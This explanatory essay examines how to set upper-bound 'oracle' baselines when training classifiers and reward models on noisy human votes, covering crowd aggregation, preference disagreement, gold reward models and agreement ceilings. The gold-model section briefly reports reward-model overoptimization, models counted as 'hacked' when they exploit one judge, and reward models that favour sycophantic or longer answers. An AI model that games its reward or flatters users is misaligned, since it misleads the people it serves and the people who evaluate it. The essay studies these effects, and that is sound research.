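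Recording the context of a comparison is sometimes enough to give it a true label. In Anthropic's public preference dataset, annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model. A pair like this has no single true label, because the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. It may have one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a researcher who knows which the annotator was judging could train a separate oracle baseline for each.

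### The population's preference as the target

The best reply to these arguments is to change what the true label is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, define it as the probability that a random member of the population prefers one answer to the other. They treat an annotator as a random draw from that population, and make one assumption:

the expected value of an annotator's label = the share of the population that prefers A to B,

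where a vote for A counts as 1, a vote for B as 0, and a tie as 0.5. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

In the example with two answers, the true label becomes 0.6, the share of people who prefer A. The forty who prefer B are no longer mistaken, and each vote is an unbiased sample of that label. This restores a meaningful ceiling when people with stable preferences disagree. The oracle baseline trains on the population's shares instead of on winners, and a model's distance from that baseline measures what the developer loses by asking too few people.

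Treating the share of people who prefer a response as the target also changes which aggregation methods are good. A plain average of the votes estimates that share without bias. Majority vote rounds 60% up to 100%, and giving less weight to people who disagree with the rest pushes the estimate in the same direction.

The assumption is demanding, though. Annotators have to resemble the people whose preferences matter, and the customers in the Pell Grant example don't resemble all the students who need advice. The task also must not push answers in one direction. If a different wording moves many ratings by 30 points, it is unclear which wording gives the population's true preference. The ox's owner could weigh it, but we can measure the population's share only by asking more people a question worded in some particular way.

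Liu and colleagues also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the label a number that training can use. But it asks annotators to predict what other people like instead of saying what they like themselves, and they may all share a misconception about other people.

Knowing what share of people prefer an answer doesn't settle what a chatbot should do either. A developer who knows that 60% prefer A still has to decide whether to give everyone A, offer a choice, or find out which group the user belongs to. The share also leaves out how much people care, so it gives no extra weight to the students who need the grants.

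A reward model that gives each answer a single score may also be unable to represent the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same shares to show that no set of scores fits. A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and so would C's over A's, but these three differences must add up to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, the best compromise gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

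An oracle baseline of this type would predict 50% even if it trained on the exact shares. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from failing to tell answers apart and one from forcing inconsistent shares into a single score. On three real preference datasets, a more detailed representation of the answers reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model that predicts a separate probability for each pair avoids the second part, so it could in principle beat the oracle baseline.

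### Comparisons that do have an answer

Whether the answer "Jacob Zuma" is correct is still a question of fact rather than taste. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues read, errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They note that errors can be hard to spot, and that people differ in how much they mind them. An annotator who misses a false claim has made a mistake, and a method that finds the annotators who check facts carefully would improve the labels. For comparisons that depend on facts, an oracle baseline trained on verified answers has the same meaning as it does in radiology.

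A single comparison can contain both kinds of disagreement. One answer may be correct but long-winded and the other brief with a small mistake, and two annotators who both notice the mistake may still choose differently. The question "which answer is more accurate" then has a true label, but "which answer is better" may not have one. Researchers who want a ceiling can ask annotators the narrower question, or score factual comparisons against checked answers and the rest against the share of people who prefer each answer. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset combines mistakes, which better aggregation could correct, with differences of taste, which aggregation should preserve.

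## Whether true-label training bounds every aggregation method

Even when every item has a correct answer, an oracle baseline isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. Some of the weak-to-strong students scored higher than the models trained on true labels. There is a proof that learning from votes can't beat learning from true labels, but it is about the best possible learners and relies on an assumption about where the votes come from. It doesn't cover a particular network trained on true labels.

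### The simulation argument

Suppose that annotators' votes depend only on the item and its true label, and that we know how likely each error is. Someone who has the true labels can then produce votes from them:

1. Take each training item with its true label.
2. Draw a vote for each annotator, using that annotator's error probabilities for this item and label.
3. Put the true labels aside and train the aggregation method on the simulated votes.

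The simulated votes follow the same distribution as real ones, so with any aggregation method, a model trained on them is on average exactly as good as one trained on real votes. The best learner from true labels is therefore at least as good as the best learner from votes, because a learner with true labels can always simulate votes and train on those.

Someone with the true labels can match a method's accuracy without knowing the panel's error probabilities, provided the method reaches that accuracy with every panel of a certain kind, such as those whose members are all right at least 60% of the time. They can simulate any panel of that kind and apply the method to its labels.

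The argument helps to interpret a score above the ceiling, though nobody would normally train a model this way. Experiments with simulated annotators usually draw the votes from the true labels, so they satisfy the assumption. If a method beats the oracle baseline in such an experiment by more than chance, the baseline's training procedure made poor use of the true labels. Its network may have overfitted, or the winning method may have averaged several models while the baseline used one. Running the winning method on votes simulated from the true labels would give a higher ceiling.

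The assumption can fail with real annotators. A radiologist looks at the whole scan, while the classifier may receive only a few measurements of it. If five radiologists split three to two, the lesion probably looked borderline, and nobody could infer that from the measurements and a biopsy result of "malignant" alone.

### How accurate combined votes can be

The ceiling can also be well above anything the votes allow. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right

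0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time. No other way of combining these votes does better if "yes" and "no" are equally common. To see why, consider the known-reliability aggregator. For yes-or-no questions where each annotator has one reliability p, the rule that Ibrahim and colleagues derive reduces to a sum:

score = ln(π ÷ (1 − π)) + the sum over annotators of ± ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where π is the share of items whose true label is "yes", and the sign is plus for a "yes" vote and minus for a "no" vote. The best answer is "yes" if the score is positive. The weights are logits, as in the model of Raykar and colleagues: 0 for someone who guesses, 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. Three annotators at 70% have equal weights, so with equally common classes the best rule is majority vote.

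The first term matters when one class is rare. If only 10% of items are positive, it equals −2.20. Two "yes" votes against one "no" add 0.85, so the best answer is still "no", and only a unanimous "yes" (3 × 0.85 = 2.54) outweighs the base rate. This rule gets 9% of the labels wrong, compared with 21.6% for majority vote. But the three annotators hardly help, because labeling every item negative without them would get only 10% wrong.

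More annotators help a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the error of the known-reliability aggregator falls exponentially with the number of annotators. For two equally common classes, a standard bound is

share of wrong labels ≤ ½ × the product over annotators of 2√(p × (1 − p)).

Each additional annotator with 70% accuracy multiplies this bound by 0.917, while one who guesses leaves it unchanged. The bound describes how quickly the error falls as annotators are added better than it describes the size of the error. For 11 annotators with 70% accuracy, the bound is 19% and the actual error is 7.8%. For 21, the bound is 8% and the actual error is 2.6%.

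Ibrahim and colleagues stress that these guarantees require known reliabilities. On the three Mechanical Turk datasets mentioned earlier, they compare majority vote with ten methods that work without known reliabilities. The lowest error rates were 29.2% on TREC (relevance judgements for text retrieval), 8.3% on Bluebird (bird photos) and 7.1% on RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). Six methods had error rates between 29.2% and 31.5% on TREC, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that those votes contain little more information about the true labels.

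Estimating reliabilities can also increase errors. A message-passing method by Karger, Oh and Shah reduced the error rate on Bluebird from 21.3% with majority vote to 11.1%. But it got 52% of the labels wrong on TREC and 40% on RTE, compared with 35% and 10% for majority vote. The method assumes that each person either always answers correctly or answers at random, which may be too simple for the TREC and RTE crowds.

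The exponential decline also requires that annotators err independently. In Ibrahim and colleagues' model, annotators with similar training form a group that shares an opinion about each item. That opinion may be wrong, and members report it with errors of their own. Adding members makes the group's opinion clearer but doesn't correct it. With four groups whose opinions are each right 70% of the time, even a thousand annotators can't exceed 78.4% accuracy. Three independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time would do as well, because a fourth equal vote only creates ties. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, aggregation methods were more accurate when they first identified which annotators belonged together.

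### More items in place of better labels

A classifier trained on labels that are 78.4% accurate can be far more accurate than its labels, because random errors partly cancel out across items.

We can estimate how many extra items this takes. Suppose that lesions with a certain feature are malignant 51% of the time and lesions without it 49%. If 21.6% of the labels are wrong at random, this difference of 2 points shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.216 = 0.568. The random scatter in the labels stays about the same, because both shares are close to a half. The number of items needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the noisy labels require 1 ÷ 0.568² ≈ 3.1 times as many items as true labels. The same calculation for larger panels gives this table:

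| Annotators per item, each right 70% of the time | Wrong majority labels | Items needed per item with a true label | Votes needed per true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| 21 | 2.6% | 1.1 | 23.4 |

If unlabelled items are free and all annotators are equally reliable, collecting one vote on each of many items is cheapest. But with one vote per item, it is hard to identify less reliable annotators, as the music experiments with a single label per song showed.

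Majority vote also discards some information, because it gives the same label to a unanimous vote of three, which is right 93% of the time, and a two-to-one vote, which is right only 70% of the time. Training on these probabilities instead would reduce the number of items needed from 3.1 to 2.7 times the number needed with true labels.

More noisy labels are needed to match each true label when the true labels are easy to predict. For items that are positive 90% of the time, estimating this share equally well takes about 6.8 times as many items with the noisy labels as with true labels. True labels vary little among such items, so most of the variation in the noisy labels comes from the annotators' mistakes.

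If the errors fall mainly on one class, extra items may not help. Suppose lesions of a certain kind are malignant 60% of the time, and annotators miss 30% of the malignant ones but never mislabel a benign one. Only 42% of these lesions will be labeled malignant. A classifier trained on those labels will call such lesions benign however many it sees, unless it corrects for the error rates. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, three annotators who label enough of the same items are generally enough to determine those rates under the Dawid–Skene model, though not which class is which.

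In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested how much more accurate a network can be than the labels it is trained on. They took 50,000 images of handwritten digits and, before training, replaced a share of the correct labels with random wrong ones. Each image then kept the same label throughout training, so the network couldn't average out the errors by seeing an image with different labels and had to generalise across images.

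| Wrong training labels | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

With 80% of the labels wrong, the network was right almost 92% of the time. This is possible because the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits. Among images of a 7, 20% are labeled 7, and only about 9% are labeled with each of the other digits. If 90% of the labels were wrong, all ten labels would be equally common for every digit, and they would contain no information.

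Guan and colleagues used the experiment to reject the intuition that label quality limits network quality. The experiment doesn't refute the limit set by true-label training, since the network trained on true labels was still the best of the three. They also estimated how many noisy labels a correct one is worth, using the mutual information between label and truth, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the right answer. A correct label for one of ten equally common digits supplies 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a label that is right 20% of the time supplies 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 such labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in their experiment about 1,000 correct labels were needed for a similar result. For a yes-or-no label with 21.6% errors, the same measure gives about four items per true label, somewhat more than the 3.1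 in the table.

Random errors are the easy case. For their main experiment, Guan and colleagues used photographs of the retina that 54 ophthalmologists, some still in training, had graded from 1 to 5 for damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw a photograph again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. For the 3,547 test photographs, three retina specialists discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a grade.

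A network trained on the doctors' average opinion disagreed with the consensus on 23.83% of the test photographs. Guan and colleagues then gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and one more for all the others. Averaging these predicted opinions reduced the error to 21.86%, and learning a weight for each reduced it to 20.58%. Estimating the doctors' reliability first and training on the corrected labels reduced the error by only 0.09 percentage points compared with training on the average opinion.

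The paper doesn't report how often the doctors themselves matched such a consensus, but their agreement rate implies a rough upper limit. If the average doctor gives the right grade with probability a, and doctors grade independently, two of them are both right at least a² of the time. Two doctors agree whenever both are right, so a² is at most the agreement rate of 0.554, and a is at most about 74%. The best network was right 79.4% of the time, so it probably outperformed the average doctor it learned from, provided that the test photographs were about as hard as those used to measure the agreement rate. How far it was from the ceiling is unknown, because no network in the experiment learned from consensus grades.

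### When votes hold more information than the true label

Sometimes a correct label is only one of several that could have occurred. For example, 70% of the lesions that look the same to a classifier might be malignant. The ideal prediction for each is then 0.7, but each biopsy gives only a 1 or a 0. A single biopsy result, used as an estimate of 0.7, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Suppose instead that we have ten votes on an item, and that each vote is a fresh draw from the same 70–30 distribution, reversed by mistake 20% of the time. The chance of a positive vote is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If v is the share of positive votes, then (v − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 corrects for the mistakes and is right on average. Its variance is

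(0.62 × 0.38) ÷ (10 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.065,

less than a third of the variance of the true label. Four votes would already be enough to beat it. A learner with ten votes would identify the more likely class 77% of the time, compared with 70% for a learner with one true label.

The advantage depends on the fresh draws. If the ten votes are all noisy copies of one recorded label, their average can at best recover that label. The variance is then 0.21 from the label plus 0.044 from the remaining mistakes, or about 0.254. The simulation argument covers this case. Someone who knows only the recorded label can make noisy copies of it, but can't produce nine more independent draws.

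Repeated biopsies of one lesion won't give fresh draws of its label, because the lesion is either malignant or not. But experts may disagree about lesions that look ambiguous, and their votes can reflect some of the same uncertainty. Training on those votes can then teach the classifier to make less confident predictions for such lesions, which a single biopsy result can't do. When an item's class is obvious, the true label has no variance, so votes offer no advantage.

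In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) found a case where training on people's votes worked better than training on the official labels. Mechanical Turk workers sorted the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide and often hard to make out, into the ten classes, with an average of 51 judgements per image. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight types of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either the official label or the share of people who chose each class. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and on images from elsewhere.

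| Test images | Measure | Official labels | Shares of human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Far | Log loss | 2.9 | 1.8 |

ImageNet-Far contains less typical members of each class, such as zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer". Training on vote shares gave higher accuracy than training on official labels for every type of network on every test set, even though the networks were scored against the official labels. An ordinary ceiling experiment would have used the networks trained on official labels as the ceiling, and the networks trained on vote shares would have exceeded it. The difference in log loss is larger than the difference in accuracy, mainly because networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when they were wrong.

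Some of this gain may come from softer labels in general rather than from what people know about the images. Peterson and colleagues checked this by taking networks that had already learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and training them further in different ways. One was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their official labels and needs no human votes. On 2,000 newly collected images, DenseNet's log loss was 0.51 after further training on ordinary official labels, 0.43 with mixup and 0.40 with vote shares, so mixup achieved about three quarters of the improvement. With a ResNet variant, mixup did better than the votes (0.45 versus 0.49). A researcher who used mixup to train the ceiling would see a smaller advantage for human votes, or none.

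On images from CIFAR-10 itself, further training worked better with the official labels than with vote shares. DenseNet's log loss was 0.14 with the official labels and 0.17 with vote shares, and several other networks showed the same pattern. This fits the argument from variance. Information about which images are ambiguous helps a network a lot when it has trained on few images, but after 50,000 it has already learned much of this. The vote shares may also differ slightly from the official labels the network has to predict.

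More detailed labels can also beat correct but coarse ones. Clinics often need to know only whether a patient's retinal damage is at least moderate. Guan and colleagues trained one network on that yes-or-no question and another on the full five-point scale, then tested both on the yes-or-no question. The network trained on five grades was wrong 9.92% of the time, and the other 11.27%. Both learned from doctors' opinions, so the comparison didn't test a ceiling. But it suggests that a model trained on yes-or-no answers, however accurate, could set too low a ceiling for methods that learn from graded votes.

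The ceiling seems much harder to pass in benchmarks that collect only a few votes per item. When Herde and colleagues tested 13 methods on seven versions of a song dataset, none matched the accuracy of the model trained on true labels on any version. With all the crowd labels, about four per song, the lowest error was 26.8%, compared with 20.2% for the ceiling. The workers were wrong 44% of the time, so the harm from their mistakes apparently outweighed anything their disagreements revealed about ambiguous songs.

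### Unequal tuning

A method can appear to approach or pass the ceiling because a researcher put more work into tuning it. A neural network's score depends on choices such as its learning rate and training time, and these can have a large effect, as they do in the music data. In the table, annot-mix has the lowest error. It learns each annotator's error rates and also trains on blends of examples.

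| | Distance to ceiling with default settings (24.6% error) | Distance to tuned ceiling (20.2% error) |
|---|---|---|
| annot-mix, default settings (33.9% error) | 9.3 points | 13.7 points |
| annot-mix, tuned (26.8% error) | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |

The gap between the same method and the model trained on true labels is 2 points or almost 14, depending on which models were tuned and by whom. When tuning is handled the same way for both, the gap is 9.3 or 6.6 points.

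It is fairer to give every model the same search for settings than to give them all the same settings. Herde and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in their benchmark, with five rounds of training and validation per combination. They also tried the common practice of finding the best settings for an ordinary network with true labels and then using them for every method. These settings are ideal for the ceiling but can be bad for a method that has to cope with wrong labels. On the songs with one crowd label each, the crowd layer had an error of 49.7% with the ceiling's settings, 41.6% with general defaults and 38.7% after its own tuning. Using the same settings for every model can therefore make the ceiling look further away than it is.

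The search needs labels to pick the best combination. Using true labels for this gives a method the same unfair help as using them to decide when to stop training. Herde and colleagues list 15 earlier studies, none of which systematically tuned its methods on noisy labels alone. Many used default settings, and others assumed a validation set with true labels.

Tuning on crowd labels works fairly well. The simplest method treats the majority vote on the validation items as the truth. Random errors lower the measured accuracy of every setting but mostly preserve the ranking of the settings. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a network that has learned the annotators' mistakes will score well on validation labels that contain the same mistakes. Herde and colleagues got more robust results by ranking the settings on several noisy measures and choosing the one with the best average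 rank.

Choosing settings with true labels was the most reliable approach across the 35 sets of labels, but the difference was small. For annot-mix on the full music data, settings chosen with true labels gave slightly higher error than those chosen with crowd labels (27.2% versus 26.8%), a difference well within the variation between runs. Researchers therefore have little reason to give a method access to true labels during tuning. The oracle baseline can use them because its purpose is to show what is possible with them.

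Guan and colleagues used the doctors' opinions on a separate set of photographs to choose settings for all their networks, including the simplest one, and used the specialists' consensus only for the final test. They also removed the grades of any doctor who had helped to grade the test photographs, so that the network couldn't score higher by learning those doctors' habits.

### Unequal costs

The simulation argument compares votes and true labels on the same items. Because true labels usually cost more, a developer with a fixed budget is instead choosing between votes on more items and true labels on fewer. For the 3,547 test photographs, three specialists had to grade every image and discuss their disagreements. An oracle baseline would require them to do the same for the 126,522 training photographs, which would be more than 35 times as much work.

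If annotators are right 70% of the time and the classes are nearly even, one true label is worth 6.25 single votes. If a true label costs as much as 20 votes and there are plenty of unlabelled items, the developer will get a better model by spending the money on votes than on true labels. This doesn't contradict the simulation argument, because the model trained on votes would have learned from many more items.

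The CIFAR-10 comparison was unequal in the opposite direction, because each image had one official label but about 51 human judgements. Workers received $1.50 for judging 200 images, so each judgement cost less than a cent, and the judgements for one image cost about 38 cents in total. The same number of judgements could have given about 500,000 images one label each.

Peterson and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but their other results suggest how it might turn out. Networks trained on vote shares for 9,000 images had an average log loss of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. DenseNet, trained on official labels for the 50,000 other images, had a loss of 0.15. The test images differed, and DenseNet may be better than the average of the eight networks, but the difference in loss is large. Collecting many votes per image makes most sense when images are scarce, or when the model's confidence needs to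 match its accuracy.

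## What can replace true labels in real preference datasets

Most of the ceilings described so far used true labels from biopsies, answer keys or simulators. A dataset of human comparisons records only which answer each annotator chose, so researchers who want a ceiling have to get true labels from another source, such as a trained reward model, experts, tasks with checkable answers or a large panel. These substitutes measure different things, so a method can be close to one ceiling and far from another.

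### A reward model as the source of truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model is trained too hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model to provide the true labels. This model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human comparisons. It scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They labelled 100,000 pairs this way, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest.

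A gold model makes an oracle baseline easy to produce because it can label any number of training pairs. It can also score answers that a language model writes later in the experiment, which a fixed set of human labels can't do.

The smaller reward models all trained on error-free labels, so they are in effect oracle baselines. Even so, optimising against them helped only up to a point. In one of the two methods tested, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The gold score then follows

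R(d) = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. The score rises until d = α ÷ (2β) and then falls. A language model trained on perfect comparisons therefore has no single score that can serve as the ceiling. Researchers need to compare it with the method under test at the same d, or compare both at their peaks.

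To study unreliable annotators, researchers can add errors to the gold labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes errors more likely when the gold scores are close, using the same type of formula as the simulated annotators in the robot experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the gold-label design with larger models, training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

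If the annotators' labels are gold labels with errors added, the gold model is right by construction, and the distance to the ceiling correctly measures how much those errors hurt performance. That measurement is less reliable when the labels come from real people and the gold model is used only to decide which labels are correct. The gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, so it probably shares some of the annotators' biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to choose longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs, and that reward models learn to favour both. A method can therefore score well by sharing the gold model's biases.

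Suppose the gold model wrongly prefers the longer answer in 20% of pairs and is right about the rest. One method has learned the same bias and always picks the longer answer in those pairs, while another judges them correctly. Both get 85% of the other pairs right. The biased method then scores 88% against the gold labels, although its real accuracy is 68%, and the better method scores 68%, although its real accuracy is 88%.

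Written instructions don't necessarily remove such biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that was following the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it.

A second judge can catch some of these problems. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used PairRM, a reward model, both to label pairs and to evaluate the finished language models. They also had GPT-4 evaluate the models, and counted a model as "hacked" if it improved according to PairRM but got worse according to GPT-4. This works only if the second judge doesn't share the first judge's biases. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) instead picks the judge whose rankings best match the consensus of four experienced annotators. This is sensible,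 but it also favours judges that share the annotators' biases.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show how hard the circularity is to rule out. They trained a gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before answering while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often. But when the researchers used the judges to train language models to write stories, the gold model gave the higher peak rating to the models trained with immediate-answer judges in seven of eight comparisons.

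The gold model also answers immediately, and every model in the study belongs to the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that some of the advantage could come from preferences the gold model shares with the judges that answer immediately. When they had another judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the immediate-answer side in 42, which is consistent with no difference. That judge was also a Qwen3 model that answers immediately, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a model began with the same line.

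A cheaper option is to treat the labels that came with a dataset as true and corrupt copies of them for training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does this, and its reward model scored 84.3% on a standard benchmark without added errors and 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary. The 8.6-point drop measures only the harm from the added errors. The original labels already contained human errors and disagreements, and the harm from those is already reflected in the 84.3% ceiling.

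### Experts and checkable answers

Expert relabelling replaces ordinary annotators' choices with those of people who have more knowledge or more time. If experts label the training pairs, an oracle baseline trained on their labels can show how much a model would gain from expert feedback. In practice, experts often label only the test pairs, so researchers can evaluate a method but can't train the oracle baseline.

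Experts also disagree. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three PhD-level annotators ranked long research reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the reports, agreement rose to about 85%. Some of the increase probably came from annotators pointing out errors that others had missed, but some may have come from people giving in. It's impossible to tell how much each contributed from the agreement rate, because the later judgments weren't independent. The benchmark's labels also started as scores from language models, which humans then verified, so those scores may have influenced the experts.

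Expert labels may also be the wrong target. A lawyer and a client can want different things from the same legal answer. A method that learns what clients prefer would seem to fall short of a ceiling based on the lawyer's choices.

In checkable tasks, the label doesn't depend on who judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes PPE, a benchmark with two parts. The Preference part contains 16,000 pairs labelled by people, while the Correctness part uses questions with known answers, so the better response is the one that gets the answer right. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also uses accuracy-based tests.

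Researchers can build a correct answer into a task that normally has none. *IsoVRBench* (2026) makes pairs of videos in which one is deliberately worse, for example because a weaker model generated it. People identified the better video in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change, and outscored the best reward model on every type. But when raters compared videos from three trained generators, with no correct answer built in, two raters agreed only 59.4% of the time.

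A checkable ceiling leaves out some of what people prefer, since a method may be excellent at spotting videos with shuffled frames but unable to predict which of two good videos people would like. Results on checkable subjects can also make preferences look easier to predict than they are elsewhere. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model predicted people's choice for 87.5% of mathematics prompts but only 74.2% of generic ones. Its accuracy was 73.9% for coding, which is also partly checkable, so checkable answers don't always make people's choices predictable.

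### The agreement ceiling

With several votes on each pair, we can calculate the best accuracy any model could reach in predicting human choices, without deciding who is right. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model predicting one random person's choice does best by always naming the more popular answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two random people agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has probability p² + (1 − p)².

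| Pairs | Share of the dataset | Two people agree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite (p = 0.9) | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| Slight favourite (p = 0.6) | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 78% |

The agreement ceiling for this dataset is 78%, higher than the 70% rate at which people agree with each other, because an ideal model always chooses the more popular answer and people sometimes don't. A model can therefore score 75% without being superhuman or having access to leaked test labels.

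The agreement rate does limit where the ceiling can be. Let s be the margin between the two answers, so s = 0 for an even split and s = 1 if everyone agrees. Then two people agree with probability (1 + s²) ÷ 2, and the best accuracy is (1 + s) ÷ 2. If A is the agreement rate over the whole dataset, the average of s² is 2A − 1. Because s is between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of s² and at most the square root of that average. This gives

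A ≤ agreement ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2.

The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. Otherwise it is higher, and for a given agreement rate it is highest if people are divided in the same proportion on every pair. If the agreement rate is 70%, the ceiling can be anywhere from 70% to 82%.

Recent datasets differ a great deal in how far their annotators agree:

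| Dataset | Who judged | Agreement between two people | Possible agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* (graphic design) | Professional designers | 58% | 58–70% |
| *IsoVRBench* (videos without a built-in answer) | Raters | 59% | 59–72% |
| Lv and colleagues (research reports) | Experts with at least a master's degree | 71% | 71–83% |
| *LegalRewardBench* (legal answers) | Human checkers | About 80% | 80–89% |

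The figure for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) comes from a blind check of about 67 pairs (5% of 1,331), so its standard error is about 5 points. The figure for *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) follows from the vote counts reported in the paper. The ranges assume that annotators are drawn independently from one population.

A reward model that predicts individual choices 70% of the time would be about as good as possible on the design data and at least 10 points short on the legal data. The 74.2% on generic prompts in *DualEval* is also hard to interpret, because without repeated votes on those prompts we can't tell how much of the remaining 26 points comes from disagreement between people. *DualEval* also left out ties, which probably removed many of the pairs that divided people most and so raised the ceiling.

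*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly treats the rate at which experts agree as the ceiling. At least three experts compared each of the 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Lv and colleagues call this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Their best model scored 65.7%, so they conclude that it has closed most of the gap and that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

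But 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could be. They also scored the model against the majority of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice because the majority picks the more popular report more often. In the example with 70% agreement, the best possible accuracy depends on the test label as follows:

| Test label | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person's choice | 78% |
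| Majority of 3 | 84% |
| Majority of 5 | 87% |
| Majority of 25 | 94% |
| Majority of 101 | 99% |

For the research reports, the same reasoning puts the ceiling for agreement with a majority of three between 71% and 92%. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the model has covered between 37% and 73% of the distance from there to the ceiling. Its remaining errors may come mostly from ambiguous pairs, as Lv and colleagues believe, but the agreement rate can't show this.

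### Panels as the answer key

As the number of votes grows, the majority's choice becomes a stable label. If 60% of people prefer one answer in a pair, the majority of a 5-person panel picks that answer 68% of the time, rising to 85% for a panel of 25 and 98% for a panel of 101. A researcher can use a large panel's majority as the true label, train an oracle baseline on it, and give the methods being tested only a few votes per pair from other people. Those votes have to come from outside the panel for the same reason that Guan and colleagues kept their test graders' opinions out of training.

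The resulting ceiling shows what a developer loses by asking only a few people, but not the harm from biases the whole population shares, because a bigger panel has those biases too.

Five people are too few for this, as the design data show. Zhu and colleagues had two panels of five designers compare images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The votes split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1%, and 3–2 on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues derive two ceilings from these numbers:

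- The average share of designers who side with their panel's majority is 74.1%. They describe this as the accuracy of one designer against the other four.
- A model that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs, and guesses on the 3–2 pairs, would score 76.7%.

Chance inflates both ceilings. Five people flipping coins would also produce a majority on every pair, and either formula would give a ceiling of 69%, even though no one could predict their votes better than chance. The first calculation also counts each designer's own vote in the majority. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting a tie as half right, lowers the figure from 74% to 60%.

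This changes how to judge the model they trained, which scored 61.1%. That is well below 74.1% but close to 60%, so the model seems to predict the panel about as well as another designer would. The comparison is rough because the model's test labels came from all five designers, and it had also trained on votes from the same people. Nine existing systems, including one trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images, scored only 49.9% to 54.3%, so none would be a usable gold model for graphic design.

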